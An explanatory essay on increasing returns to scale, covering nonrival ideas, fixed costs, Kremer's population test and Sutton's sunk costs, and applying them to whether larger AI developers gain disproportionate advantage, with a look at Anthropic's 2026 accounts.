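# Increasing returns from shared ideas, fixed costs and learning by doing, and whether they favour the larger AI enterprise

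## What it means for returns to scale to increase

Returns to scale describe how output changes when a producer multiplies all its inputs by the same factor. Returns are constant if output rises by that factor, decreasing if it rises by less and increasing if it rises by more. Here, an AI enterprise is any company, state project or group of AI systems that owns compute (the processing power of computer chips), does research and runs models. If returns increase, an enterprise with twice the resources of another is more than twice as strong, so two equal enterprises would have more total strength if they merged. If returns are constant, merging would not change their total strength.

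### Adding one input and multiplying all of them

Returns to scale describe how output changes when a producer multiplies all its inputs by the same factor. This is easy to confuse with adding more of one input while holding the rest fixed, which normally brings diminishing returns. A researcher's tenth chip, for example, adds less output than the first. We can't infer returns to scale from this, because the other inputs haven't changed.

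*Growth and Ideas*, a textbook chapter by Jones (2007), uses the formula Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital such as machines, L is labour and A is the stock of ideas. Suppose a workshop starts with eight machines, eight workers and a stock of ideas equal to one.

| Machines (K) | Workers (L) | Ideas (A) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 24 | 8 | 1 | 11.5 |
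| 16 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 2 | 32 |

With the number of workers fixed, eight extra machines add 2.1 units of output, and the next eight add only 1.5. Doubling both machines and workers exactly doubles output, so returns to those two inputs together are constant. If ideas double as well, output quadruples, so returns to all three inputs together are increasing.

The exponents in such a formula are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, so the exponent 1/3 on K means that one per cent more machines raises output by a third of a per cent. The sum of the exponents on the inputs being scaled up gives the returns to scale. The exponents on machines and workers add up to one, which means constant returns, and including ideas raises the sum to two, which means increasing returns.

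This only works with totals. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) points out that rewriting a constant-returns formula in terms of capital per worker makes the exponents seem to add up to more than one, although nothing about production has changed. Describing an AI enterprise by its compute per researcher can lead to the same mistake.

### Rival and nonrival goods

The last row of the table doubled ideas along with machines and workers. Doubling ideas is odd because a second copy of a design adds nothing to what the enterprise knows, whereas a second machine does as much work as the first. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, sorts goods by two properties that explain this difference.

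A good is rival if using it in one place prevents its use in another at the same time. A chip and an hour of a researcher's work are both rival. A design, an algorithm or a set of model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) is nonrival, because any number of people or machines can use it at once. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Romer treats rivalry as purely a matter of technology, but excludability as a matter of both technology and law. For example, the owner of a computer program can rely on encryption or on a legal ban on copying.

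Goods can be rival, excludable, both or neither. Most ordinary goods are both. A space in a shopping-centre car park is rival but in practice not excludable, because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. Basic scientific research is neither. In Romer's account, the goods that matter most for growth are nonrival but at least partly excludable. The weights of an AI model fit that description when the developer keeps them secret. If the developer publishes them, they remain nonrival but are no longer excludable.

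Romer contrasts a design with a human skill such as the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and neither person can be in two places at once. A model's skill at addition is closer to a design, because copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with creating them. But each running copy still occupies chips, which are rival. A thousand automated researchers can therefore share one set of weights, which counts as a single idea, but each needs its own share of compute.

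Nonrival goods usually have a fixed cost, one that does not depend on how much the enterprise produces. Jones gives the example of an antibiotic that costs $800 million to develop and $10 a dose to make. The average cost is $810 a dose at one million doses and $20 at eighty million. The cost of developing an AI model before anyone uses it is also fixed.

Excludability is seldom complete. Where it fails, knowledge gained by one enterprise spills over to others, who use it without paying its full cost. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give an example from AI. Many language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and were largely inspired by work on computer vision.

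### Output, ideas and research

Output can be written as Y = A^θ X, where X is the bundle of all rival inputs, A is the level of technology, and θ is the elasticity of output with respect to technology, or how strongly ideas raise output. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) uses the same form with labour as the only rival input. Doubling X alone doubles Y because, as Romer argued, a producer can always build a second, identical plant. Doubling both A and X multiplies Y by 2^(1+θ). That factor is four if θ is one, as in the table, about 2.8 if θ is a half, and two if θ is zero, in which case ideas have no effect on output.

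Nothing in that formula tells us how an enterprise comes by a higher A. Chips have a price, and twice the money buys roughly twice as many, but nobody sells a doubling of knowledge on those terms. Economists describe the making of knowledge with an idea production function. In words, the progress an enterprise makes this month depends on how much research it does this month and on how far its technology has already come. In symbols:

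dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast technology improves, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The argument depends on the other two parameters.

λ is the effect of more effort at one time. If λ is one, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is a half, they make it only 41 per cent faster, because they duplicate one another's work or spend their time coordinating. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the same equation, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

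β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls fishing out. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role plainer, since the growth rate of technology is then δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is zero, a team of fixed size can keep up the same percentage growth for ever. If β is one, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve. Above one, even the absolute size of each step shrinks. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort, and found it falling in nearly every field they examined.

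The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates the equation over time and finds that A^β grows in step with the sum of all past research, adjusted for duplication. If an enterprise had done twice the research at every date, its level of technology would therefore eventually be 2^(λ/β) times as high. This means r is the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles throughout. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, takes λ as 0.75 and β as 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which makes r about 0.31. Doubling research then improves technology by about 24 per cent.

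Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that when AI systems do all the research and better technology enlarges the research workforce in proportion, progress fades if r is below one, holds its pace at one and accelerates above it. Their r counts only research labour as an input and holds compute roughly constant, so it is lower than it would be if every input grew, just as extra machines alone did little for the workshop. Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but both versions exceed one when λ is greater than β.

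Together, the two formulas give the returns to scale of a whole enterprise, including its research. An enterprise that doubles its rival inputs in production, and has also done twice as much research throughout, ends up with 2^(1+θr) times the output. Jones calls the quantity corresponding to θr the overall degree of increasing returns. If θ is 1 and r is 0.31, an enterprise with twice the resources produces about 2.5 times the output.

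The product θr is also safer to quote than θ or r alone because, as Tadepalli notes, technology has no natural unit. Measuring technology by its square would halve θ and β and double r, but leave θr unchanged.

All this assumes that an enterprise uses only its own ideas. Jones warns against applying that assumption to countries, since nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only from the discoveries of researchers in Luxembourg. Similarly, a small AI developer that reads everything its larger rivals publish can grow by using their ideas as well as its own.

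### Three senses of "disproportionately stronger"

When people say that a larger AI enterprise would be disproportionately stronger, they may mean that it gets more output per unit of input. This is the strict sense of increasing returns, and it concerns the level of output. An enterprise that produces 2.5 times as much as a rival from twice the resources gets about a quarter more output per unit of input. That advantage may last for decades without growing.

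They may mean instead that it has a faster growth rate. If β is zero, a larger research effort means permanently faster growth. If β is above zero, doubling the effort speeds growth up for a while, until harder problems bring the rate back down. In that case, growth can hold steady in the long run only if research effort keeps expanding, and the growth rate of technology then equals r times the growth rate of research effort. As Jones stresses, the long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows rather than on its size, so a large enterprise and a small one that each expand their research by 10 per cent a year end up improving at the same rate.

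People who say that returns increase may also mean that a leader's advantage over its rivals widens, which depends on how the lead is measured. Suppose two enterprises follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. Once both reach a stretch where capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, though it is still six months ahead. Ord has this kind of case in mind when he warns that AI systems that speed up AI research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

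Increasing returns and a widening lead can each occur without the other. An enterprise can have increasing returns while the ratio of its output to a smaller rival's stays fixed permanently. A lead can also widen when returns are constant at every scale, because the leader reinvests more of its income than the rival does.

There are five views on which of these advantages, if any, a larger AI enterprise has. Economists in Romer's tradition hold that returns increase because an enterprise that doubles its rival inputs can use its existing ideas in both halves. A second view is that fixed costs favour the largest developers, who can spread the cost of creating a model over the most use. A third is that producers learn from experience, so unit costs fall as cumulative output rises and the larger producer gains a lasting advantage. Some economists hold instead that ideas are getting harder to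 find, so each advance takes more research than the last and a larger effort gains less than its size suggests. A fifth view is that knowledge spreads to rivals too quickly for size to give much advantage.

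## The view that nonrival ideas make returns increase

Paul Romer's argument for increasing returns begins with copying a factory. If its owner builds a second one with the same machines, equally skilled workers and the same materials, the two together will make twice as much as the first did alone. Doubling these rival inputs is enough to double output, because the new factory can use the existing design and the owner doesn't have to pay anyone to invent the product again. If the owner also improves the design, output more than doubles.

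Romer writes this with a function F(A, X), the output that a producer gets from ideas A and rival inputs X. Let λ be any number greater than one. It is only a multiplier here and has nothing to do with the λ that measures the effect of research effort. Copying the factory gives

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

and, as long as better ideas raise output at all,

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

Returns are constant in the rival inputs alone, and they must therefore increase once ideas are multiplied too.

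Romer's example is a maker of computer disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer writes "trillion", but the error doesn't affect the argument.) With 20,000 hours of engineering, the firm could have designed a 30-megabyte drive for the same factory and workers to make.

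| Engineering hours | Factories | Workers | Megabytes per drive | Storage per year (million megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 200 | 30 | 6 |

Doubling every input multiplies output by 2^(1+θr) in the earlier notation. In Romer's example it triples output, so θr is about 0.58. But Romer made up the figures. If the extra 10,000 hours had improved the drive by only two megabytes, output would have grown by a factor of 2.2, and θr would be about 0.14. We can conclude from the argument that returns increase, but we need evidence to know by how much.

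Some economists deny that a firm can double its output by copying, since it may have a gifted manager or some other input that it can't duplicate. Romer (1989), in *Increasing Returns and New Developments in the Theory of Growth*, replies that such a manager is a rival input and belongs in X with the other rival inputs. The claim is about what would happen to output if the firm doubled everything in X, whether or not it can. This seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but a real enterprise may get much less than the formula suggests if its best people are scarce and it can't hire or train more like them.

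### Why price-taking competition cannot pay for ideas

A firm is a price taker if it is too small to affect the price it sells at. Competition among such firms pushes the price down to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Each input then earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it would add.

The workshop from the previous section has eight machines, eight workers, a stock of ideas equal to one and an output of eight. An extra machine adds output at a rate of one third of a unit, and an extra worker at a rate of two thirds. If each is paid at that rate, the machines receive 2.67 units in total and the workers 5.33, which uses up all eight. Output also rises in proportion to ideas, so by the same rule the owner of the ideas would be due another eight units, and the workshop would owe twice what it produces.

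This is an instance of Euler's theorem. *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019) explains that with constant returns to the rival inputs, paying each of them its marginal product uses up all the output. If the disk-drive firm sold at marginal cost, its revenue would cover wages and the interest on the factory, leaving nothing to pay for the 10,000 hours of engineering. A patent lets the owner of a design charge for it but doesn't restore price-taking competition, because using the design once more still costs society nothing, so any positive charge is above marginal cost.

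In *What Assumptions Matter for Growth Theory?*, the economist Dietrich Vollrath reduces the problem to three claims that cannot all be true: returns are constant in the rival inputs, the owners of nonrival inputs earn something from them, and rival inputs earn their full marginal product. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model gives up the second claim, since its technology improves on its own over time and every firm may use it for free. Karl Shell, in the 1960s, had the government pay for research out of taxes. Romer gives up the third claim, because a firm with sole control of a design can sell above marginal cost and use the difference to pay for the design.

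Firms in Romer's model have modest market power. Each firm controls the design of one distinct good, and anyone may pay to create another. New firms enter until the margin on each good only just repays the cost of designing it, so the economy has many small monopolists earning normal returns. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, lists the existence of many firms among the basic facts a theory of growth must fit, and rules out any model in which one monopolist would produce the economy's entire output. His argument shows that inventors need some control over price, but not that the largest firm takes over the market.

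### Earlier statements and Romer's change of view

The underlying observation is old. Jones quotes a letter of 1813 in which Thomas Jefferson compares receiving an idea to lighting a candle from another person's, which does not dim theirs. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that the cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people will use it. Later in the decade William Nordhaus built this into a model of growth and found, in what he called a "peculiar result", that income per person could keep rising in the long run only if population did.

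These economists wrote mostly about whole economies. Wilson (1975), in *Informational Economies of Scale*, made the argument for a single firm. In his examples, a firm can buy information about technology. Its physical production has no economies of scale, but the firm as a whole does, because better information justifies operating at a larger scale, which in turn justifies buying better information.

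Suppose that a $1 million study would cut a firm's production costs by one per cent, and that the firm would use the result for one year. A firm that spends $50 million a year on production would save only $500,000, so it would lose money on the study. A firm that spends $500 million would save $5 million. Its lower costs would let it expand, and as it grew, more studies would become worth buying. Wilson found that the best size for such a firm has no upper limit.

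That result depends on the firm being limited by the cost of information. People in an organisation also need time to process what they learn, and *real-time* models of the firm take this into account. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, returns are more likely to decrease when the firm is limited by processing capacity than when it is limited by the cost of collecting data.

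Romer came to increasing returns within the firm after making a mistake in his 1986 growth model. In that model, a firm's output depended on its own research results, capital and labour, and on a public stock of knowledge to which every firm's research contributed. Romer's mistake was to assume that a firm had to double its research results, along with its capital and labour, to double its output. Returns were therefore constant for each firm and increased only for the economy as a whole, through knowledge that nobody paid for. Alfred Marshall had used a similar device in 1890. The device allowed Romer to keep price-taking competition, and it meant that a large firm in the model had no advantage over a small one.

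But research results are nonrival. A firm can use them in two factories as easily as in one, so it should be able to double its output by doubling capital and labour alone. By 1989 Romer described his earlier assumption as a finesse, and in 1994 he called it a "sleight of hand". The 1990 model drops the assumption and gives the firm itself increasing returns. It could do so because Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz had published a method in 1977 for modelling many firms, each with a monopoly of its own product. The 1990 model also makes an economy with more skilled people grow permanently faster, a feature that Jones corrected in 1995.

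### Kremer's test on population and technology

If ideas are nonrival, larger populations should make faster technological progress. Jones points out that adding one computer makes one worker more productive, while writing the first spreadsheet program made any number of workers more productive. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and more people can create more ideas.

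Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years. No record of technology levels covers that period, so Kremer used population in its place. He assumed, following Malthus, that population grew until income fell back to subsistence, so better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. He also assumed that each person had the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Twice as many people would then improve technology at twice the rate, and the growth rate of population would be proportional to its size. If technology instead improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow at the same percentage rate whether the world held five million people or five hundred million.

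Until recent decades, the estimates fit well with the idea that population grows at a rate proportional to its size. Population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 per cent a year. Across 37 periods, Kremer found that annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and that the fitted line passed close to the origin, as proportionality requires.

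Kremer considered whether technology could have sped up its own growth without any help from population. He calculated that a doubling of technology, such as the world saw after the Second World War, would then have had to raise its growth rate eightfold, but nothing close to that happened.

Kremer also compared separate regions, which avoids relying on world totals. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between five regions. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. These are his figures for about 1500, shortly after Columbus restored contact.

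| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Levels of technology followed the order of land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainlanders' boomerang and spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions still inhabited would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

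One in 24 is not overwhelming, and the evidence is weaker still if land area brought other advantages. A larger land mass is likely to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, for example. The model also fits the sizes of the differences in density less well than their order. When Kremer set research productivity to match the Old World's density, his model gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate. That match also required research productivity about six times as high as the world totals imply. He suggests that poor data and differences in land quality may explain part of this.

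The earliest population figures are weak too. Researchers commonly obtain them by multiplying the area of inhabited land by the population densities of modern hunter-gatherers, so some of the apparent growth may only reflect people moving into new continents. Since the 1960s, the population growth rate has fallen even though population has kept rising. Kremer can account for this by assuming that people have fewer children once they are rich enough, but he already knew about the slowdown when he added that assumption.

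Kremer's results support the view that more people produce more ideas, at least over very long periods, but they are a poor guide to how much an extra researcher adds today. One of his calculations, which combines the historical pattern with modern growth rates, gives λ as 1.2 and β as 0.6 in the idea production function, so r is 2. That is more than six times the 0.31 quoted earlier for the modern economy. Much of the difference arises because Kremer counts the whole population as research effort, and the number of professional researchers has grown much faster than the population.

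Kremer's comparison also works only because the regions had no contact. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, which he used as a source on Tasmania, treats isolation as one reason technology developed more slowly in Australia and the Americas. Where ideas can travel, even slowly, Kremer does not expect the more populous country to have better technology, because each country can use the other's inventions.

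### The objection that only copies of ideas matter

Michele Boldrin and David Levine accept that any number of people can use the same theorem at once, but they deny that this matters to economics. In *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, Boldrin and Levine (2002) argue that people use copies of an idea rather than the idea itself, and that each copy exists in someone's head, in a machine or in some other good. A copy of a computer program takes up memory on a particular computer. Someone who wants to make a second wheel must first spend time studying the original. These copies are as rival as any other good, so Boldrin and Levine see no reason why production should have increasing returns.

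Boldrin and Levine go on to show how an inventor could earn a living without a patent. At the start there is only one copy of the invention, and whoever buys it can use it or make more copies from it, which takes time. Suppose that a year's use of the original is worth $1 million, and that the copies a buyer could make from it have a present value of $9 million. Competing buyers will then bid the price up to $10 million, and the inventor will go ahead if the invention costs less than that to create. Faster copying need not reduce this price to zero, because some buyers will always pay to have the invention early. Boldrin and Levine point to a film's first-run cinema takings and a book's early hardcover sales.

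Jones's exposition contains a reply to the claim about returns. A second factory may well need its own copy of the blueprint, and its engineers may need months to learn the design. The copies and trained engineers are rival inputs, so they belong in X and the owner doubles them along with the machines, but nobody has to design the product again. Romer also said in 1990 that nonrivalry is an idealisation, and that his argument needs only that copying an idea costs very little compared with creating it.

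Boldrin and Levine answer that even a tiny amount of rivalry can overturn the standard results. It can overturn those about whether competition rewards inventors, because a price slightly above zero is very different from zero when there are many buyers. But it's hard to see how a little rivalry could remove the advantage of scale. In their model, an inventor who pays for two originals instead of one will have twice as many copies at every later date, which is a kind of constant returns. However, an enterprise that wants twice the output has no reason to invent its product twice unless copying is so slow that waiting for a second copy costs more than inventing it again. Copying may be that slow for a craft that takes years to learn, but it isn't for a computer program or a set of model weights.

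Boldrin and Levine's account of the market has its own problem, because an inventor with the only copy has a monopoly and would normally restrict supply to keep the price up. Waldmann's *Thoughts on Euler's Theorem Denialism* (2015) quotes a 2008 paper in which they acknowledge this initial monopoly but still assume that the inventor behaves as a price taker. Romer made the same complaint, according to Noahpinion's *Paul Romer on Mathiness* (2015). Boldrin and Levine are probably right that inventors can often earn enough by being first, without patents. But being first is profitable because nobody else has the invention for a while, which is much the same as the temporary market power that Romer thinks inventors need.

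### From a whole economy to one enterprise

Romer's argument applies to any group of producers that can use the same ideas. Across an economy, firms share ideas by buying one another's products, licensing one another's designs and hiring one another's staff, so the group is large and the case for increasing returns is strong. Whether a single enterprise gains from being large depends on which of its ideas others can also use.

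Suppose two disk-drive firms each have one factory and their own 10,000-hour design for a 20-megabyte drive. Together they make 4 million megabytes a year. If they merge and put all 20,000 hours into one design, they make 6 million. They would also make 6 million if they stayed separate, paid jointly for the 20,000-hour design and both used it. The extra output comes from using the better design in both factories, which doesn't require a merger. Romer makes a similar point about countries. Two closed economies may each have to invent the wheel, but if they trade, one can invent the wheel while the other invents the harness. He concludes that a large home market is no substitute for trade with the rest of the world.

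A large enterprise's advantage in output can exceed its advantage in resources when it can keep its ideas to itself. Suppose one firm has two factories and the 30-megabyte design, while its rival has one factory and the 20-megabyte design. The larger firm has twice the resources but makes three times as much, 6 million megabytes against 2 million. If the rival gets the better design, through a licence or a leak, it makes 3 million, and the larger firm's advantage in output falls to two to one, the same as its advantage in factories.

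## The view that fixed costs favour the largest AI developers

A larger producer can spread a fixed cost over more output. This argument is simpler than Romer's, because it works even if the producer never improves its product. If developing a model costs F, and running it costs c for each job it does, the average cost of q jobs is

F/q + c

As q rises, the first term shrinks and average cost falls towards c, the marginal cost. The ratio of average to marginal cost is 1 + F/(cq). This ratio is also an elasticity, the percentage increase in jobs that the developer gets from one per cent more spending.

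Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to develop and $10 a job to run.

| Jobs | Average cost | Average cost ÷ marginal cost | Average cost at twice as many jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $110 | 11 | $60 |
| 100 million | $20 | 2 | $15 |
| 1 billion | $11 | 1.1 | $10.50 |

If a developer runs 10 million jobs, a rival twice its size has a cost per job 45 per cent lower, which would probably be decisive. If the developer runs a billion jobs, a rival twice its size has a cost per job less than 5 per cent lower, and the smaller developer could make up that difference with a better electricity contract. Returns to scale are therefore strongly increasing for small developers and nearly constant for very large ones.

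One developer can still serve the whole market more cheaply than two, however large the market is, because two developers would each have to pay the $1 billion. Economists call this a natural monopoly. But at a billion jobs, the second developer adds only $1 billion to a total bill of $11 billion, and customers may gain more than that from having a choice. On this argument alone, a developer's size matters less as the market for AI grows, unless the fixed cost grows too.

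### Why firms raise the fixed cost themselves

The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms choose much of their fixed cost. A soft-drinks company decides how much to advertise, and an AI developer decides how much to spend on its next model. Sutton calls these endogenous sunk costs. They are endogenous because the firm sets them, and sunk because it can't recover them if it leaves the market.

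A simple model illustrates his argument. Customers spend a total of S on a product, and N equal firms decide how much of it to make. Each firm earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost F. New firms enter until S/N² just covers F, so N = √(S/F). If F is $1 billion, a $4 billion market has room for two firms and a $100 billion market has room for ten, so the market becomes less concentrated as it grows.

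Now let each firm pay for a better product, and suppose that one per cent more quality raises F by γ per cent. Firms go on spending until a further improvement would no longer pay for itself. The number of firms then satisfies

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

and S has dropped out. If γ is 1, the market has room for two firms whatever its size. In the $4 billion market each spends $1 billion on quality, and in the $100 billion market each spends $25 billion. A larger market makes it more rewarding to have the better product, so the two firms spend the extra revenue on outdoing each other and leave no room for a third.

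Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries. Larger markets could support a less concentrated industry where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, but even the largest markets stayed concentrated where firms advertised heavily, as in soft drinks.

If AI resembles the soft drinks industry, fixed costs will still matter however large the market becomes. But they limit the number of firms without favouring the largest. In the simple model, the surviving firms are all the same size and earn only enough to cover their costs.

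### Training once and running many copies

How far spending improves an AI model is an empirical question, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, give a rough estimate in *Train once, deploy many* (2025). Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. A developer can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could on training one person. With twice the compute, a developer can run twice as many copies and train a better model, which makes every copy more productive.

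Let T be the compute that a developer uses to train a model, I the compute it uses to run it (often called inference), and f(T, I) the resulting output. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions. One is that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so that f(T, I) = g(T) · I for some function g. The other is that a developer can trade training against running without changing output:

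f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

for any x, where c is a positive constant. If c is 1, a developer that trains with a tenth of the compute can make up for it by using ten times as much to run the model.

Developers can make this trade in either direction. Having a model write out its reasoning in steps, or generating many answers and keeping the best, uses more compute each time the model runs. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one costs more at the start but saves compute on every later job.

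Setting x equal to T in the second assumption gives f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c), which equals g(1) · I · T^c by the first assumption. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I · T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, or 2^(1+c).

Erdil and Besiroglu take c to be around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling the compute quadruples the output. The factor would be 2.8 if c were 0.5, and 2.3 if c were 0.2. The formula is the earlier one for a whole enterprise, 2^(1+θr), with c in place of θr. Returns increase far more at c = 1 than at the 0.31 used earlier for the economy as a whole. The larger developer has this edge over a rival only if it keeps the weights to itself.

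In Sutton's terms, T^c is the quality of the product. Raising quality by one per cent takes 1/c per cent more training compute, so γ is 1/c. The market would have room for two developers if c were 1, and for three or four if c were a quarter. Both models are too simple to give a forecast, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already three strong competitors. Still, together the models give a reason to expect a few developers rather than dozens.

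Erdil and Besiroglu also apply their formula to a hypothetical economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all of them. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training compute roughly doubles too, and the stock's growth rate rises by a factor of 2^c. Growth therefore accelerates without any research. This result depends on chips never wearing out and on training compute accumulating forever, as if a developer never had to train a new model from scratch.

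#### Where the formula stops working

Developers can trade training compute against running compute only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A tiny model cannot do the work of a large one, however long it runs. But an enterprise that scales up both kinds of compute together stays within that range, and Erdil and Besiroglu prove that this is enough for their argument to hold.

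Suppose that c is 1 and the trade works as long as neither kind of compute is more than ten times the other. An enterprise with 100 units for training and 10 for running could get the same output from 10 for training and 100 for running. If it then cut the running compute from 100 to 1, output would fall a hundredfold. It would have 10 units for training and 1 for running, which is a tenth of what it started with of each kind, and would produce a hundredth of the output. Conversely, ten times as much of both kinds of compute gives a hundred times the output.

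A stricter limit is the minimum compute a task needs. A model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce a word, but if returns increased without end, a large enough enterprise would eventually need less. So past some amount of training, a model stops getting better at the task, and returns to compute become constant. Nobody knows how near that point is for most kinds of work, but it probably comes much sooner for sorting email than for scientific research.

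A developer that produces more may have to cut its price to sell it all, so revenue can grow more slowly than output. Erdil and Besiroglu leave prices out to keep the argument simple, though they expect them to dampen the gains. Suppose that doubling compute quadruples output, and that customers buy two per cent more whenever the price falls by one per cent. To sell four times as much, the developer has to halve its price, so its revenue only doubles. A company's accounts could therefore show constant returns to compute even when its output has strongly increasing returns.

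### Anthropic's accounts

In October 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer and the maker of the Claude models, applied to sell its shares on the stock market and made detailed accounts public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It added third-quarter results a week later. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

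Revenue in the second quarter was nearly 15 times that of a year before, while spending on compute and infrastructure was four times as high, according to *AI*, a newsletter article on the filing (Parekh, 2026). The table combines figures from Tully, Parekh and *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Some of the compute figures are calculated from the published ratios and totals.

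| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute tripled between late 2025 and the middle of 2026, as we would expect if it were spreading a fixed cost over more customers. But as Sacra notes, the ratio counts compute for research as well as for serving customers, so it is not a profit margin on each sale. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) puts the share that went to serving customers at less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of the year.

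Spreading the fixed cost of research cannot explain all of the improvement in revenue per dollar of total compute. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on running its models. Its revenue was $4.6 billion, or $1.70 for each dollar it spent on running them. If that ratio had stayed the same, revenue per dollar of total compute could not have exceeded $1.70 even if research had cost nothing, but it reached $2.10 in the second quarter of 2026.

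So Anthropic must also have earned much more from each dollar of running compute. Downing estimates that it earned at least $5.40 per dollar in the first half of 2026, more than three times the 2025 figure. The inputs are rough, since the 2025 split rests on press reports of the company's own projections, but small errors would not explain such a large difference.

Better models could have caused this, as Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies, because a better-trained model gets more work out of each chip. More efficient software for running models would have had the same effect. Customers may also have become willing to pay more as Anthropic's coding products became popular. The accounts are good evidence that a developer's finances can improve very quickly as it grows, but we can't infer c from them.

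In the third quarter, however, revenue rose by 47 per cent while compute costs rose by more than 75 per cent, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company blamed the loss mainly on two items. One was $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, which has nothing to do with scale. The other was $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at a much higher price than Anthropic pays under long contracts.

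That purchase made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. In the average-cost formula c is constant, but chips are scarce, and a developer that wants many more at once has to pay more for each. This puts a large, fast-growing developer at a disadvantage, though the disadvantage may be temporary, because Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million in the same quarter, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may have been a cause. Excluding share-based pay and the donations, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

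### A fixed cost that keeps coming back

The pharmaceutical company in Jones's example pays once to develop its antibiotic and can then sell it for many years, whereas an AI developer has to pay again for each new generation of models. Developing a generation also costs far more than its final training run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority went on final training runs for released models. Most of the rest went on experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in March 2026.

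A developer that knew exactly what to do could build the same model for a fraction of the cost, so most of F is the cost of producing ideas. A rival who learns the results can avoid part of that cost.

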